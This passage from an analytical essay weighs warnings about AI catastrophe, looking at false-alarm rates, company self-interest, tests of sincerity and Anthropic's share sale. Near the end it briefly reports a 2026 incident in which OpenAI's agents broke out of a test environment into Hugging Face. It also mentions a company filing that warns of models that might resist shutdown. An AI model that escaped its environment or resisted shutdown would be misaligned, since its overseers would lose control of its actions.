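In the top row, about six in seven alarms are false, but a danger is still almost three times as likely to be real after an alarm as before it. In the earlier example of acting or waiting, early action is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 5%, so a listener in that position should act on an alarm even though it is probably false. Silence is also informative, because only five of the 670 dangers that nobody mentions are real, which is less than 1%.

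If someone always raises the alarm, hearing it again should not change a listener's estimate of the risk, so a 5% chance remains 5%. Critics who say "they always say that" are right to ignore such a person, but they often go further and treat the alarm as evidence that all is well. In the fable, the boy's repeated shouting did not make the wolf less likely to come. Listeners also learn nothing from a company that always says its products are safe. In both cases they have to rely on other evidence, such as test results and outside inspections.

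Past false alarms help show which row of the table applies. If people raise alarms about 60% of unreal dangers rather than 30%, an alarm increases the chance that a danger is real only to 7%. But a list of false alarms isn't enough to estimate the share of unreal dangers that prompt alarms. That also requires a count of the unreal dangers that nobody raised an alarm about, and those leave few traces.

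Several alarms are stronger evidence than one only if the people who raise them judged the matter independently. With the rates in the top row, a second independent alarm would raise the chance from 14% to 32%, but one that only repeats the first would leave it at 14%. Many signatures on an open letter can therefore add less evidence than they seem to.

A change of mind is usually more informative than a repeated warning. When Geoffrey Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, he said he had previously thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, so another warning from him gave listeners little new information. His arguments could still be correct, but people would have to judge them on their merits.

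## Are the warnings sincere or self-interested, and does it matter?

An alarm is weaker evidence of danger the more often people would raise it when nothing was wrong. Someone who profits from an alarm has a reason to raise it more often, and many critics think profit explains much of the talk about imminent and dangerous AI.

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads its target's inflated claims. For example, a writer who warns that a social network's advertisements can control people's minds is repeating what the network would like advertisers to believe. Vice applied the idea to AI when introducing its podcast interview with Vinsel, and suggested that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

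Vinsel's own complaint was mostly about critics. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he scolded academics who denounce the harms of technology but prefer to study new inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. That complaint no longer fits the study of chatbots, which many people use, but it still fits the study of superintelligence, which doesn't exist.

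Companies can deliberately exploit the same effect. The newsletter The State of AI calls the result an "apocalypse premium", the extra value investors give a company whose product seems dangerously powerful as well as useful. If AI could replace everybody, its market would include every job. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. When the company later released it, little happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. She adds that in studies going back to the 1940s, people, especially educated or sceptical ones, found an argument more persuasive when the speaker admitted its weaknesses. An executive who worries publicly about his own product may therefore seem unusually honest.

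Anthropic's warning about Mythos was good publicity, but it was also true, since Olson reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. She sees the warning as a repeat of the one about GPT-2, but that comparison is only partly right because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote in a September 2026 column for GZERO Media that AI companies gained from excitement before their share sales. He thinks their leaders exaggerate, sometimes strategically and sometimes subconsciously, although the underlying risks are real. An essay in Prospect also blames journalists, saying that after Coxon resigned and Hubinger backed him, most reporters assumed that people who build the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of the risk was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow.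 Oh my god."

### Fear as distraction

Some critics think alarm also hides what companies are doing now. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine, O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves indispensable as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment and few rules. In O'Sullivan's view, these warnings draw attention away from people already affected by AI, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm.

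The AI Now Institute thinks even opponents of the AI industry help the industry, through a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. In the Institute's view, people who campaign against all-powerful AI persuade others that such AI exists and that America must keep it from China.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term dangers seriously but point out that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A discrimination lawsuit, by contrast, costs money this year. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) applies similar reasoning to investors, who lifted Anthropic's shares 17% above the sale price on the first day. They will get rich if the fears are overblown,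 and if the fears are correct, a bad investment will matter less than their other problems.

This explains why a company can comfortably talk about extinction, but not why it would ask governments to act on the warning, since a halt to training would hurt AI companies immediately.

The best evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms comes from Britain. In September 2023 the government quietly disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics while its new Frontier AI Taskforce, led by a technology investor, was hiring researchers to study extreme risks. Ministers might have closed the board anyway. Experiments on public opinion give the claim less support, because headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

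AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that the 2023 pause letter was meant to distract politicians from the European Union's AI Act. It compares the letter to the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system that it says Elon Musk promoted to undermine a high-speed railway in California. But academics with no AI company to protect, such as Bengio and Russell, also signed the letter. If the aim was distraction, the letter failed, since the Act became law with its rules on present harms.

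The critics also disagree about what companies gain from raising alarm. O'Sullivan thinks it helps them avoid regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its rivals. Bremmer thinks companies that can't build data centres fast enough would welcome a slowdown. Each may be right about some company at some time. But if any request a company makes can be explained by self-interest, then the requests alone are not evidence that the company is self-interested.

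Sacks's version of the accusation is the easiest to check. A month before he made it, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety plan. That requirement would do little to hurt start-ups.

### The argument from Habermas

A more philosophical version of the charge starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding, and not just to get their way, implicitly claims that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners. Critics who have applied this to warnings of extinction doubt all three claims:

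- **Truth.** They argue that it is people who think, not brains, so nobody could build a mind by reproducing what a brain does.
- **Sincerity.** Many of the people who warn would profit from AGI, and OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.
- **Rightness.** The warnings depend on Western and utilitarian ideas that much of the world has never accepted.

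The lobbying is real evidence. The argument about minds matters less, because a program that can break into a power grid's computers is dangerous whether or not it thinks as people do. Even if the argument were correct, it would not show bad faith, since people often sincerely believe false things. The critics concede that they can't know the speakers' motives and that some warnings are probably honest.

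### Who warned before it paid

Warnings about superintelligence are older than the products they are said to advertise. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, just over a decade ago, with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone found specific safeguards. Ordinary people had hardly encountered AI then. O'Connell didn't believe the warnings, so he has no reason to make their history look better than it was.

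Some early warners, however, had ties to the industry's funders. Ball (2025) notes in *The end is nigh* that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. According to the LPE Project, the billionaire technology investor Peter Thiel financed Yudkowsky's institute. Donors can influence what a charity says, but Yudkowsky came to say that nobody should build superintelligence, which seems to go against a technology investor's interests.

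Others who warn about AI have little to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. A former British defence secretary, about to retire from the House of Lords, wrote for the think tank RUSI that superintelligence was a threat on the scale of nuclear war and that governments should prohibit it. An essayist in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* came to think disaster more likely after hearing a warning from someone who seemed free of the biases the essayist suspected in others. That reaction is sensible, although people without a financial interest can still want attention or want to be proved right.

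Companies also have good reasons to play down danger, as tobacco firms did for decades, because customers, insurers and regulators tend to avoid or restrict dangerous products. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called AI companies' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount Huang's reassurance.

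None of these motives shows whether a claim is true. A plumber who says a pipe is about to burst will earn money from replacing it, but inspecting the pipe is the way to check the warning.

### Lies, motivated beliefs and beliefs that pay

People who call a warning self-interested may mean very different things.

| Explanation | What the speaker privately thinks | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
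| Lying | The claim is false or unproven | Emails, meetings or spending contradict it |
| Motivated belief | The claim is true, but the speaker has avoided looking hard for reasons to doubt it | The belief shifts when the speaker's interests do |
| Sincere belief that happens to pay | The claim is true, for reasons unconnected with money | The speaker held it before it paid and keeps it when it costs |

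In the 1980s, DARPA's Robert Cooper came close to lying when he frightened Congress with a Japanese project that he thought was far behind. Few people who have met Anthropic's leaders think they are doing the same. Albergotti, a technology editor with long experience of corporate spin, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". *Prospect* suggests something closer to motivated belief, arguing that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

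An industry can also lean towards alarm without anyone deceiving themselves. People who think AI will soon transform the world are the most likely to start an AI company, and investors tend to favour founders with the grandest expectations. These founders may all be sincere, but as a group they will expect more from AI than people who looked at the same evidence and chose other careers.

Two beliefs are common at Anthropic. One is that superintelligence could kill everyone, which many people outside the company also think. The other, which Coxon described when he resigned (Fortune, 2026), is that rivals will build it anyway, so the most careful company should get there first. Motivated reasoning is more likely in the second belief because it justifies the company's existence and its employees' pay, so listeners should be more suspicious of it.

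A sincere warning doesn't excuse the conduct of the person who gives it. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took him at his word and was appalled. Exaggerating to sell shares would have misled investors, but if Hubinger meant what he wrote, he was helping to build something that he thought had more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere and calls the company hypocritical for that reason. Anthropic answers that its absence would make the world less safe.

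### Four tests of sincerity

Outsiders can't observe a speaker's sincerity directly, but some behaviour is hard to fake for long. They can check whether speakers' private forecasts match their public ones, whether speakers make sacrifices, whether they give dates and revise them when a prediction fails, and whether they support rules that would bind them.

#### Private and public forecasts

On the eve of Anthropic's share sale, at least 80 technology researchers, executives and academics signed the "MisAnthropic" statement, which called the company reckless. One signatory, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, said Anthropic's leaders warned the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while "boasting to prospective investors" that it was their competitive advantage, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*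 (2026).

Both messages contain the forecast that AI will speed up the making of better AI. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing described this as a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors of existential risk and of models that might resist shutdown. So Tegmark has found a serious conflict of interest, but the forecast was not secret.

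In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote privately to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit. It matches what Altman has since said in public, which is evidence that he wasn't lying. But Musk was already worried about AI and Altman wanted his support, so the message was partly a sales pitch.

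#### Costs

Daniel Kokotajlo has given clearer evidence than most people who publish short timelines that he believes them. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It refused to lift limits on military use of its models, which led to a legal battle with the government that was still going on in November 2026. The refusal hurt the company, but it concerned surveillance and weapons, not superintelligence. Its main promise about dangerous models was its 2023 safety policy, which might have required it to pause development even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause alone, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não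 é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Someone who sincerely feared less careful rivals might also have dropped the promise to pause, because pausing alone would let those rivals take the lead. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, when making the promise required little sacrifice. It withdrew the promise as the danger the promise covered came closer, which is what we would expect if self-interest had shaped its beliefs.

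A sacrifice is much stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement. MacInnes reports in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that Coxon insisted his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say that too. His resignation is better evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* cites reporting that the company's employees shrugged off the share sale that made thousands of them millionaires, but this is weak evidence because they already had the money.

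#### Dates

O'Sullivan thinks AGI always seems to be five to twenty years away, near enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for the forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves makes a similar complaint in his account of deep hype. Both describe speakers who avoid specific predictions, but some prominent speakers now make them. Olson notes that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that AI could automate all professional tasks within eighteen months, so anyone can check his claim in August 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have published probabilities, graded their own predictions and moved their dates both later and earlier.

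This test measures accountability better than sincerity. Yudkowsky and Soares name no date for superintelligence, but they say they don't know when it will come, and an honest person who doesn't know should say so. An insincere speaker can safely name a distant year. Speakers reveal their insincerity when they postpone the date each time it arrives without explaining what went wrong.

#### Rules that bind the speaker

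In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most capable models, but by 2025 he opposed such rules. Musk signed the pause letter while setting up his own AI company. Yet in 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that would have covered his own models, while OpenAI opposed it.

Anthropic asked California to narrow a bill that would have let the state punish unsafe practices before a disaster happened. After the bill was amended, the company said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Center for AI Safety, which published the MisAnthropic statement, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. The Center also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, so it is unlikely to think the danger is imaginary.

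Of the three, Altman's changes of position fit motivated belief best, though growing competition with Chinese companies by 2025 could also explain them. No single test is decisive, because a company can support a rule it already complies with or oppose one that is badly written.

### When the motive should count

We can use false-alarm rates to calculate how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose again that a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. The table compares three speakers who raise the alarm at different rates.

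| Speaker | Raises the alarm if the danger is real | Raises it if the danger is not real | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains nothing either way | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Loses by speaking | 50% | 5% | 34% |

A warning raises the estimated chance of danger slightly if the speaker profits from giving it, and a great deal if the speaker loses by it. Silence from people who would lose by speaking lowers the chance only from 5% to about 3% in this example, because half of them would stay quiet about a real danger.

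Contracts can make former employees' silence even less informative. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of using severance agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, and of backing down only after OpenAI was criticised for the same practice. Anyone who knows about such clauses should learn almost nothing from how few of them complained.

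These figures matter most when a listener has only the speaker's word, as with a claim like "We have seen things inside the company that make us expect superintelligence by 2028." Even then, ignoring insiders completely would be a mistake. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI's progress, but outsiders underestimated it by more. It makes more sense to expect a predicted advance later than an executive says than to assume it won't come.

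A speaker's motive hardly matters once outsiders can check the evidence. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, Hugging Face itself reported the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents to the FBI, so nobody needs to wonder whether OpenAI invented it to impress investors. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape from a test environment, but it doesn't show how close superintelligence is.

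Evidence is harder to interpret when a company withholds it. Anthropic redacted the most informative parts of METR's report on its research, but METR's staff had seen them, so readers do not have to rely on the company's word alone. They have less to go on without an outside check. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model before its release.

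When a company warns of danger but hides the evidence, the danger could be smaller or larger than it says. The company may want investors to overestimate what its models can do and regulators to underestimate how dangerous they are. A listener should become less certain, without assuming that the danger is smaller.

City AM also quotes a reply to the charge of marketing hype: "Either way, governments must now step in." Whether that follows depends on what governments would do. Independent inspection makes sense whether or not the warnings are hype, because inspectors would expose exaggeration and give early notice of a real danger. A halt to development would do a lot of good if the warnings are roughly right, but would mostly waste time and money if they are not.
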